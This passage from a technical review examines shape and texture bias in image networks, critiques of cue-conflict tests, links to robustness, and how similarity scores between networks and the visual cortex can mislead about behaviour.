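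Kirichenko and colleagues find further evidence for the role of the readout in the last row. The network in that row does better than the ordinary one on all three test sets, which suggests that it learned better shape features, yet its shape bias is no higher. They conclude that its last layer may give texture more weight. But fine-tuning can change the earlier layers too. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that fine-tuning a stylised network on ordinary images cut its shape bias from about 81% to 20%. The network relied more on texture afterwards, even though fewer of its hidden units detected textures and more detected objects and parts. Adversarially robust networks showed a similar mismatch, since they had more texture units than ordinary networks but were biased towards shape. Counting the features in a representation can therefore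 give the wrong idea of which ones the network uses.

### Do shortcuts survive retraining?

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, objected that retraining reduces the influence of shortcuts but does not remove it. They reproduced the Waterbirds result, then applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the collection have a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. To fill this gap, the researchers added patches to some of the malignant images used for retraining and testing.

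| Lesion | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

It is unclear from these figures how much the original network relied on the patch. If it had treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have done worse on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without, and it did not. It may have missed cancers mainly because they made up only 12% of its training images. Retraining on balanced data would also correct that problem. After retraining, the network was more accurate on lesions with a patch, whether benign or malignant. The new readout may have learned to tell the added patches from the real ones.

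The objection rests more on what Le and colleagues saw in individual units. Retraining set 96% of the readout's weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds, so it discarded many units, including some that responded only to patches. Some of the units it kept responded only to the lesion. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch, and to the patch when there was one. A linear readout can't separate these two responses, because it can only give the whole unit more or less weight. Le and colleagues judged what units responded to from maps of where they respond in an image. They warn that such maps may be inaccurate and that the result may not hold for other data.

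*Complexity Matters* (2024) found a cleaner separation. When one readout was trained to use the shortcut and another to use the proper feature, both on the same frozen network, very few units had large weights in both readouts. Retraining in the usual way improved accuracy by lowering the weights on the shortcut's units relative to the others. The two findings are compatible if most units respond to one kind of feature and a few respond to both.

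*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer, so a new readout trained on that layer cannot use them. Training the readout on features selected from all layers significantly improved accuracy in the worst-performing group on several standard benchmarks.

These criticisms show limits on how much a new readout can change a network's behaviour, but the counterexample still holds because the behaviour changes while the representation stays fixed.

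### Shape information in networks that answer by texture

A representation can contain substantial information about shape even if a new readout trained on stylised images raises shape bias only to 34%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) measured this information directly in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They froze two networks trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet, and trained linear probes on their activations for cue-conflict images. One probe classified shape and another classified texture, with 16 classes for each. The table compares the probes at the last convolutional layer with the networks' own answers.

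| Network | Probe names shape | Probe names texture | Network names shape | Network names texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% | 16.3% | 41.1% |

In one layer of AlexNet, a probe identified an image's shape more accurately than its texture (chance was 6.25%), but the network itself named the texture more often. Someone who examined only that layer could have wrongly predicted that the network would favour shape.

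The probes had an advantage over the networks because they were trained on cue-conflict images, where they had to make the distinction being tested. Their results show that shape information was available, but not that a readout trained on ordinary photographs would use it. Shape and texture nearly always agree in such photographs, so ordinary training does little to favour shape.

Shape also became harder to decode after the last convolutional layer. The probes' accuracy fell through AlexNet's fully connected layers, and it fell in ResNet-50 when the network averaged its activations over the image. Part of the preference for texture therefore arises between the last convolutional layer and the final classifier. These steps belong to the readout if researchers compare two networks at the last convolutional layer, but they have already shaped the representation if the comparison is at the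 last hidden layer.

Another experiment by Hermann and colleagues shows that representations matter too. They took ResNet-50s trained in different ways, froze the convolutional layers, and trained a new readout for each on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Shape bias was 14.4% for a network trained to recognise altered copies of the same image and 21.9% for one trained on labels. It was 37.0% for SimCLR, which also learns by matching altered copies but alters the images more heavily, and 40.4% for a network trained on labels with SimCLR's alterations. The readouts were all trained the same way, so the 26-point range came from the representations.

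It is unclear whether a similarity score such as CKA would reveal the difference between texture-reliant and shape-reliant networks. One could test this by computing the score between an ordinary network and one trained on stylised images, and checking whether lower similarity goes with a larger gap in shape bias. A literature search found no such measurement. Smith and colleagues joined the two kinds of network, but this mainly tested how well the front network had separated the classes.

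The closest study, *Shape or Texture* (2021), estimates how many of the dimensions in the last hidden layer encode shape and how many encode texture, as a share of the total, for three networks trained on either ordinary or stylised images.

| Network | Ordinary: shape / texture dimensions | Ordinary: shape bias | Stylised: shape / texture dimensions | Stylised: shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
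| ResNet-50 | 14.1% / 40.2% | 22.1% | 26.2% / 23.3% | 81.0% |
| AlexNet | 18.0% / 30.6% | 42.9% | 26.0% / 21.5% | 75.5% |
| VGG-16 | 15.3% / 37.9% | 17.2% | 26.6% / 21.5% | 77.4% |

Training on stylised images clearly changes the representation in the expected direction. But the networks trained this way still devote more than a fifth of their dimensions to texture, nearly as many as to shape, although they classify images by shape three to four times as often as by texture. The shares of dimensions don't predict smaller differences in shape bias either. Ordinary VGG-16 has slightly more shape dimensions and slightly fewer texture dimensions than ordinary ResNet-50, but a lower shape bias. The shares also don't indicate what CKA would be, because they leave out how much the activations vary along each dimension.

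### Changing the preference with a prompt

Rewording a question to a vision-language model can change the readout without any training. In these models, an image encoder, usually taken from CLIP (a model trained to match images with captions), passes its activations to a language model, which answers questions about the image. The wording of the question affects only the language model, so the encoder's representation of an image stays the same.

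Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave vision-language models the cue-conflict images with a lettered list of the 16 classes and asked which option best described each image. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, much higher than for an ordinary ResNet-50 but lower than for people. They then changed the instructions, for example by asking for the primary shape. They also had a language model write a series of prompts, giving it the shape bias and accuracy from each prompt before it wrote the next.

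Changing only the prompt moved shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on how often the models named either the shape or the texture. In one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape bias differed by 23.3 points between the most texture-oriented and most shape-oriented prompts. That is nearly twice the change Kirichenko and colleagues got by retraining a ResNet-50's readout, although the models are too different for a close comparison.

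Steering with prompts never made a model abandon its usual cue altogether. The neutral prompt often gave much the same result as prompts asking for shape, so most of the movement was towards texture. The automatic search also used the test images themselves, so the effective prompts it found might not work as well on other images. Similarly, when Geirhos and colleagues told human participants to ignore shape and name the texture, their shape bias fell only from 96% to about 70%.

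Gavrikov and colleagues compared whole models with their encoders to see what the language model adds. They tested each encoder alone by picking the class name whose CLIP representation was closest to the image's. Adding the language model changed shape bias by between −9.5 and +7.4 points. They also used Cohen's kappa to measure how far each model and its encoder made errors on the same images, counting only the shape as correct. Kappa never exceeded 0.79, so a good share of the answers changed even where shape bias hardly did.

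In three models whose confidence Gavrikov and colleagues could inspect, nearly all of it went to a single answer. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most likely answers for only 17.7% of the images. The researchers conclude that the encoder supplies both cues and the language model suppresses one of them. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers note that very different designs could behave differently.

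### Removing one cue at a time

All these comparisons rely on cue-conflict images. The networks with retrained readouts do give different answers on these images, but the claim that they rely less on texture depends on whether the test is valid. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test is flawed in several ways. The texture sources also carry colour and fragments of shape, such as contours. The texture covers the whole image, while the shape occupies only part of it. The human participants answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

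Burgert and colleagues measured reliance differently, by weakening one cue at a time and recording how much accuracy fell. They selected 50 photographs for each of 16 categories, mostly images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. No participant saw two versions of the same image. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

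| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent convolutional network) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

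Disrupting local shape reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with basic training far more than reducing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. The networks' preference for texture on cue-conflict images could partly reflect the bits of shape in the textures.

The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks, because the changes were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, nearly the same filter left about half of the texture in the images, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Removing more texture might have lowered accuracy further. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape. Still, shuffling leaves the texture within each piece intact, so a network that needed little besides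 that texture should have kept more than 28% of its accuracy.

The two tests also measure different things, so a network can do badly on one and well on the other. The readout that weights shape by 0.4 and texture by 0.6 has a shape bias of 0%. If a filter removes the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, the sum is still +0.4, so the network still classifies it as a cat and loses no accuracy. The network follows texture when the cues conflict, but it can classify images without texture when they agree. Burgert and colleagues therefore cast more doubt on the usual interpretation of shape bias than on the scores.

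Comparisons between networks are safer, since they were all tested on the same altered images. Without local shape, one ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy and the other kept 62%, although they have the same architecture. Modern training often includes erasing parts of images, which may have prepared the second network for shuffled pieces. Among networks with the same architecture, those for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

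### REFINED-BIAS

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. They had 88 people identify the shapes and textures in these images and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. Networks also had low accuracy when they could choose from all their ImageNet classes instead of the 16 categories, averaging 4% for shape and 21% for texture. Shape bias is then a ratio between two small numbers. A rise in the ratio is also ambiguous, because the network may have become better at recognising shape or only worse at recognising texture.

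Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 images from 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each image presents one cue in as pure a form as possible. Human agreement on these images was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Instead of counting right answers, the benchmark uses the rank $r_i$ that the network gives the correct class of image $i$ among all its classes:

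$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

The score is 1 if the correct class is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, and 1/100 if it is hundredth. The benchmark measures sensitivity to shape and texture separately. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

The ordinary ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the cue-conflict images but 0.49, or no preference, on the new benchmark, REFINED-BIAS. Kim and colleagues then tested 32 ResNet-50s with different training. On the cue-conflict images, adversarial training raised the preference for shape more than methods designed to do so. On REFINED-BIAS, it had no significant effect on the preference and did not increase sensitivity to either cue. Training on images with conflicting shapes and textures raised the preference for shape significantly on REFINED-BIAS but not on the cue-conflict images.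 That group had only three networks, so even a large increase on the cue-conflict images could have missed significance if it varied between them.

Kim and colleagues' argument is somewhat circular, because they judged the benchmarks partly by whether the results matched their expectations, one of which was that adversarial training should not affect the preference. REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network recognises shape and texture separately, using different categories for each. It never presents conflicting shape and texture cues in the same image, so a preference of 0.49 doesn't predict which cue the network would follow in that case.

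### Visual anagrams

A third test leaves texture out of the comparison. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Because both pictures contain the same pieces, only the arrangement can distinguish them. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both objects correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or 1.2%.

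Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks on the anagram task. A ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, while the best networks, which were transformers trained either without labels or on captioned images, came close to human performance. Accuracy on ImageNet did not explain the differences. A transformer trained on labels had an ImageNet accuracy of 76.4% and an anagram score of 23.6%, while one of the same size trained on captions had an ImageNet accuracy of 75.0% and an anagram score of 77.8%. As a check, the researchers included BagNets, which process only small patches of an image at a time. These scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so clues at the borders between pieces were not enough to solve the task.

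The correlation between anagram scores and shape bias was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Three methods that raise shape bias (training on stylised images, adversarial training, and keeping only the most active units in each layer) improved anagram scores little or not at all. The result for adversarial training matches the one from REFINED-BIAS, although the two tests have little in common. For stylised images, the tests may be measuring different aspects of shape. A network could learn to use outlines and distinctive parts, which would help on REFINED-BIAS, without learning how the parts fit together.

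Doshi and colleagues also compared how similarly the networks represented pairs of these images. Some pairs were made from the same pieces but showed different objects, and others were made from different pieces but showed the same kind of object. In the ResNet-50, the same-pieces pairs had more similar representations in every layer. In a large caption-trained transformer, the same-pieces pairs were more similar in the early layers, but the same-object pairs were more similar by the last layers. Across the networks, the more a last-layer representation grouped images by object, the higher the anagram score, with a correlation of 0.80.

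Here, differences in representation did go with differences in behaviour, under favourable conditions. The researchers measured both on anagram images, which expose the difference between the networks, and they used a layer close to the output. They also measured one property that they expected to matter for the task, rather than comparing whole representations as CKA does.

### Does shape bias go with robustness?

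Interest in shape bias comes largely from the claim by Geirhos and colleagues that increasing it makes networks more robust. The evidence from the ResNet-50s that Kirichenko and colleagues compared is mixed. The network trained on stylised images has by far the highest shape bias, 81.4%, but is slightly less accurate than the ordinary network on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. The network that is most accurate on ImageNet-C has a shape bias of only 34.7%. But if robustness means the share of its accuracy on clean images that a network keeps on corrupted ones, the stylised network does best, at 63%, and the ordinary one does worst, at 52%. Whether these six networks support the claim therefore depends largely on whether the measure of robustness corrects for accuracy on clean images.

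In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), Gavrikov and Keuper ran a much larger test. They collected 48 ResNet-50s that were trained only on ImageNet images and differed only in how they were trained. They used a single architecture because architecture affects both shape bias and robustness, and so could create a correlation between them. They measured accuracy on four groups of tests and computed its rank correlation with shape bias.

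| Tests | Networks without adversarial training | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | No significant correlation | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Corrupted and naturally difficult photographs | No significant correlation | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Sketches, renditions and stylised images | Moderate positive correlation | Best at a shape bias of about 50% |
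| Adversarial attacks | No significant correlation | Best at a shape bias of about 50% |

Across all 48 networks, higher shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. It went with higher accuracy on sketches and renditions, which is unsurprising because such images lack the textures of photographs. This correlation may also arise partly because the group includes stylised images much like those used to define shape bias. Networks with nearly equal shape bias could differ considerably in accuracy. The most texture-biased network, with a shape bias of 13%, did 10.4% worse on a set of naturally difficult photographs than the best network, which had a shape bias of 17%.

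Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that shape bias alone can't explain how well a network performs on new kinds of image. They cite an earlier counterexample by Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and colleagues, who altered training images in a way that raised shape bias but not accuracy on corrupted images. They also acknowledge that the adversarially trained networks in their own collection were nearly identical apart from the attacks used in training, so the trends within that group may not apply more widely.

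Experiments by Hermann and colleagues fit this pattern. They raised a ResNet-50's shape bias in stages from 19.5% to 62.2% by distorting colours, adding blur and noise, cropping less and training longer. Accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.9% by the time shape bias reached 48.7%, then stayed about the same. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Yet when they compared 16 architectures with the same training settings, higher shape bias went with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues found the same reversal on cue-conflict images. On REFINED-BIAS, a preference for shape went with higher accuracy in both comparisons, so part of the conflict may come from the images used to measure shape bias.

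Doshi and colleagues later found a clearer link with robustness when they replaced shape bias with the anagram score. Across their networks, the correlation with accuracy on noisy images was 0.81 for the anagram score and 0.62 for shape bias. The correlations with reliance on the object rather than the background were 0.76 and 0.32, respectively. But these networks differ in architecture and in the amount and kind of training data, which Gavrikov and Keuper excluded as sources of variation. Large transformers trained on huge datasets might do well on both anagrams and noisy images without one ability causing the other. Computing anagram scores for the 48 ResNet-50s would show whether the link holds when only the training method varies.

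## Texture-reliant networks that resemble the visual brain

Researchers also use similarity scores to compare networks with brains, often with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual pathway in monkeys and people that helps them recognise objects. Networks trained on ImageNet score highly against IT on RSA, which compares tables of distances between images. But as Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) point out in *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, many of the same networks classify images by texture, while people rely mainly on shape. Researchers dispute what the cue-conflict test measures, but networks and people clearly respond to its images differently.

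There are two obvious explanations. The RSA score may reflect something other than shared features, in which case the network and IT are less alike than they seem. Or IT may represent objects much as the networks do, and people may use that representation differently than the networks do.

Different kinds of network can resemble IT. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* (2021) compared nine networks, with 8 to 201 layers, to human brain scans. After the networks were trained on object recognition and their features were reweighted to fit the brain data, all nine predicted IT well. This kind of fitting can also pick the wrong network. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) used networks to simulate human judgements of similarity, then checked whether the best-fitting network was the one that had produced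 the judgements. It was the right one less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgements.

### Different features, matching distance tables

The distance tables don't record which features make two images close or far apart. A glossy balloon and a light bulb are alike in both surface reflectance and overall shape, and a dog differs from them in both. If all the images in a set follow this pattern, a system that represents only reflectance will have a similar table to one that represents only shape. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) call this a mimic effect in the revised version of their paper, *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

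The simplest simulation uses points in a plane instead of images. In one system, the similarity of two points depends on the straight-line distance between them. In the other, it depends on the angle between them as seen from the origin. Each set of inputs has 50 points scattered around each of two centres.

| Set | Centres | Distance between centres | Angle between centres | Correlation between the two systems' tables |
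|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 76° | High |
| B | (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 0° | Low |

In set A, points in the same cluster are close in both distance and angle, and points in different clusters are far apart in both, so the tables match. In set B, the cluster centres are just as far apart but lie in the same direction, so only the first system separates the clusters. The points in set B are also more scattered. Neither system changed, so the choice of inputs alone turned a high score into a low one. Dujmović and colleagues call this a modulation effect.

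They then produced both effects in image networks:

1. Fine-tune a VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, to classify CIFAR-10 images. At its last convolutional layer, compute the typical distance between every two of the ten classes.
2. Choose a position in the image for each class, so that the distances between positions match the distances between classes. The researchers searched until the rank correlation was above 0.9.
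3. Add one pixel to every image at the position for its class, and train a second VGG-16 on these images.
4. Compute the RSA score between the two networks on 50 test images, five from each class, with and without the added pixels.

The second network classified images perfectly when they had the pixel and performed close to chance when they did not. The first network ignored the pixel and did equally well with or without it. Yet on images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks, while on images without the pixel it was low. Dujmović and colleagues repeated the procedure with pixel positions that were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the class distances. These networks also relied entirely on the pixel, but their RSA scores were much lower on images that contained it.

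A single pixel can produce a distance table similar to a network's because the table contains little detail about individual images. Ten classes have 45 distances between them, and the researchers could adjust 20 coordinates to match those distances. The 50 test images form 1,225 pairs, and in 1,125 of these the two images come from different classes. The five images from each class were also the most typical ones, which probably made differences between classes matter even more.

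Dujmović and colleagues argue that the two networks differ in how they represent objects, because if only their readouts differed, the score would not depend on where the pixels were. The low score on ordinary images also supports this conclusion.

The example is compatible with inferring behaviour from representation, provided both are measured on the same kind of image. The two networks have similar distance tables and give the same, correct answers on images with the pixel, while both the tables and the answers differ on images without it. It would be a mistake to measure similarity on the first kind of image and predict behaviour on the second. Comparisons with brains often do something similar, since researchers compute the score on natural photographs, where shape and texture go together, and then ask about images where they conflict.

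### Do real image sets have this problem?

Dujmović and colleagues next tested whether a network could match a brain in the same way. They used recordings from macaque IT for 3,200 images in eight categories, and trained networks from scratch on copies of the images with a small white patch added. They placed the patches so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the monkeys' responses. These networks relied entirely on the patch, but on images that contained it they got about the same RSA score with IT as a network trained on ImageNet. The supplement to another version of the paper, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports no significant difference (p = 0.38). When the comparison used distances between individual images instead of categories, the patch networks scored higher than the ImageNet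 networks.

The monkeys had seen the images without patches, so they and the networks received slightly different inputs. The researchers had also fitted the patch positions to the monkeys' responses, and natural features are unlikely to match a brain's distances so closely by chance.

Their last simulation answers the second of these criticisms. They used a well-known set of images of human and animal faces and bodies, natural objects and artificial objects, and placed the pixels by hand without using brain data. Pixels for living things were close together and far from those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to one another than to those for bodies. Averaged over five such arrangements, the networks' RSA scores with human IT did not differ significantly from those of networks trained on natural images (p = 0.65). With random positions, the scores were significantly lower.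 Following the hierarchy of categories clearly helped, although a non-significant difference does not prove that the scores equalled those of networks trained on natural images.

Ordinary features probably follow the same hierarchy. A dog is more like a cat than an aeroplane in shape, colour and texture. A network that used only texture could therefore get a high similarity score when compared with a brain area that used only shape. Dujmović and colleagues say that this could happen in existing studies, but that they have not shown that it does.

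Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, found a case in real data with Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. Using the images and recordings from the macaque simulation, they found that a good proportion of the networks' success in predicting IT came from the backgrounds of the images rather than the objects. Brain-Score's predictions rely mostly on linear regression, so the problem is not confined to RSA.

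A small part of a network's representation may account for most of its similarity to the brain. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for dimensions shared by networks with different designs, tasks and training data. They reduced each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions with little effect on its similarity to human brain scans. They conclude that artificial and biological vision share a core of universal features. That would be a real similarity, but if fewer than ten dimensions account for nearly the whole score, two networks could differ in all the others and still look equally similar to the brain. Deleting components from BERT showed that behaviour can depend on dimensions that hardly affect a similarity score.

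### Images that only the network recognises

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, compared networks with people on images very unlike ordinary photographs. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural image, although the two may look different. The researchers made metamers by image inversion, starting from random noise. Each later layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so images that match at one layer also match at the later ones, and the network gives them the same label. The researchers accepted a metamer only if its activations matched those of the natural image far better than two random images match each other, and if the network gave both images the same label.

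People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. If a network ignores only differences that people also ignore, people should recognise its metamers. People usually recognised metamers made from early layers, because these looked much like the original photographs. Their accuracy was close to chance for metamers made from the last layers of five standard networks, and many of these images looked like noise. One of the five networks ranked first at the time on the benchmark for predicting brain recordings, and three others were in the top eleven. Networks trained on larger datasets or without labels gave similar results, as did two networks that recognise spoken words.

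The readout can't explain these failures, because the matched layer has nearly the same activations for the photograph and the noise, which leaves a readout almost nothing to distinguish them by. People distinguish them at once, so the network's representation has lost information that people use. The test doesn't show where people keep that information, since their answers may draw on any part of the visual system, not only IT.

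Texture bias is not the cause either. Feather and colleagues found that people were no better at recognising the metamers of two networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, which reduces texture bias. Adversarial training did make metamers more recognisable, whereas training with random changes of the same size did not. But more robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified AlexNets were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one far better than those of the other.

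Similarity to the brain was also a poor guide to how recognisable a network's metamers were. Across 26 networks, recognisability did not correlate significantly with the Brain-Score result for any of four visual areas, after correction for multiple tests. One reason is that the networks' brain scores were fairly close together. The two measures were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to 0.92 for IT, so noise was not the main obstacle. In the speech networks, the correlation between metamer recognisability and how well the networks predicted responses in the auditory cortex was −0.06, and RSA led to similar conclusions.

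Other networks usually failed to recognise these metamers too. Metamers that were easier for people to recognise were also easier for other networks, so much of the gap between a network and people comes from quirks of that particular network. This agrees with what Nanda and colleagues found when they showed one ordinary network's inverted images to another. People may have quirks of their own, but nobody can check this by making metamers for a human brain. Feather and colleagues think the networks' quirks are avoidable, because adversarial training and some changes in architecture reduced them considerably.

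The metamer test can rule a network out as a model of human vision, but passing it proves little. A network that copied its input would pass, since its metamers would be copies of the original photograph. The test also doesn't measure how often people and networks disagree on natural images, which almost never resemble these metamers.

### Texture-like representations in visual cortex

The evidence so far suggests that networks and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) may be less alike than their similarity scores imply. Studies of the visual cortex support the other explanation, that IT itself represents objects in a texture-like way.

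In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (2022), Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner made synthetic images with the same complex features as a photograph of an object, but in scrambled positions. People could easily pick out the real object from among the synthetic images. Jagadeesh and Gardner could not make the same choice using brain scans of the areas that respond selectively to categories such as faces, or using the activations of networks trained on ImageNet. The same brain signals did predict how well people sorted images into categories, so poor measurements were not to blame.

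These areas did carry some information about arrangement. When Jagadeesh and Gardner weighted the brain responses differently for each image, the weighted responses were more sensitive to whether the features were in their natural places. They concluded that the cortex provides a set of texture-like features which later processing can combine to recognise objects. Jagadeesh (2022) builds on this in a doctoral thesis, *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, proposing that attention and the task at hand select and integrate these features.

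Recordings from monkeys also show a bias towards texture. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports responses in macaque IT to unfamiliar objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. IT responded to both shape and texture, but texture was easier to decode. When the researchers used the responses to decide which of two images matched a third, the responses favoured the image with the same texture over the one with the same shape, about as strongly as the networks did.

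This result avoids the main problem Dujmović and colleagues identified. Shape and texture did not vary together in these images, so a system that represented only one could not match a system that represented the other. The similarity between networks and IT, at least in their preference for texture, is therefore not just a product of confounded photographs. Monkeys' responses to familiar objects may still be organised more by shape.

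Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, looked for the same tendency in people. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 participants who saw photographs, the same objects without their backgrounds, and synthetic textures made from the photographs. They used five kinds of network to predict the brain responses. When people looked at a photograph, the networks' activations for the corresponding texture predicted the responses almost as well as activations for the photograph itself, although nobody could identify the object from the texture.

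Loke and colleagues conclude that networks predict brain activity largely because both networks and the brain are sensitive to texture. The study's textures also share simpler properties with the photographs, such as local colour and contrast, which may explain some of the result. Scalp electrodes can't show whether the signal came from areas involved in recognising objects.

Networks that share a preference for texture may still represent textures differently. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, compared networks' Brain-Score results with how well their texture representations matched human perception, and found no connection between the two.

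If IT does favour texture, a texture-reliant network's high RSA score partly reflects a real similarity, and the mistake is to expect the network to behave like a person. People and networks would then differ mainly in their readouts, like the networks in Kirichenko and colleagues' study before and after their last layers were retrained. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the metamers show differences that changing the readout couldn't remove.

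### Training networks to be more like brains

Comparing finished networks can't show whether making them more similar to a brain would change their behaviour. Joel Dapello, Kohitij Kar and colleagues tried to increase the similarity directly in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2022). They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of six macaques and fine-tuned networks to match the recordings while still recognising objects. They then measured similarity to IT in animals whose recordings they had not used for training. Networks more similar to IT made errors more like people's and resisted adversarial attacks better.

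The improvements carried over to images with different visual properties, but not to kinds of object missing from the monkey recordings. The training apparently changed only how the networks handled particular categories, which limits what we can conclude from the experiment about similarity in general.

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths compared 491 vision models' alignment with human judgements to how well the models learned new categories from a few examples. The relationship was U-shaped. Models that were very similar to people or very different from them did well, and those in between did worst. A low similarity score therefore doesn't imply poor performance. The most human-like models also performed better on difficult natural images and under distribution shift, but since these were existing models,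 the human-like ones may also have had better training in other respects.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained networks on human judgements of similarity. In each judgement, a person sees three images and picks the odd one out. The researchers used these judgements in three stages:

1. Take a large vision model and fit a linear transformation of its representation, so that its choices of the odd one out match people's. This model becomes the teacher.
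2. Use the teacher to judge a very large number of triplets of ImageNet images, chosen so that two of the three are usually more closely related.
3. Fine-tune other networks, the students, so that the distances between their representations of these images reproduce the teacher's judgements.

The teacher matched people's choices 61.7% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits the score to about 66.7%. The students changed most when the three images came from broadly different categories. A vision transformer trained on labels rose from 36.1%, hardly better than guessing, to 65.7%, and DINOv2 rose from 57.4% to 68.6%. Both final scores are above the 61.9% agreement between individual people because the test compares each network with the majority's choice.

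Odd-one-out choices are fairly weak evidence about behaviour, because the networks' choices come directly from the distances between their representations. Better agreement with people on this task is therefore close to another measure of representational similarity. Response times are a more independent check. People take longer over difficult triplets, and the students' uncertainty tracked those times better after training. For the broad categories, the correlation rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

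The strongest evidence comes from ordinary classification tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the students' representations before and after fine-tuning:

| Test | Result of the fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Learning from one example per class, 10 datasets | Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases; for DINOv2 on pictures of pets it rose 2.7-fold |
| Broad categories with different subtypes in training and testing, 4 datasets | Accuracy rose for every network on every dataset |
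| Natural images that networks often get wrong | Accuracy rose for every network, by up to 9.5 percentage points |

Each network got a new readout of the same kind before and after fine-tuning, so these gains came from changes in the representation. Fine-tuning also made the networks' representations much more alike. In this case, the researchers pushed representations towards a common human-like structure, and performance improved in most of the tests.

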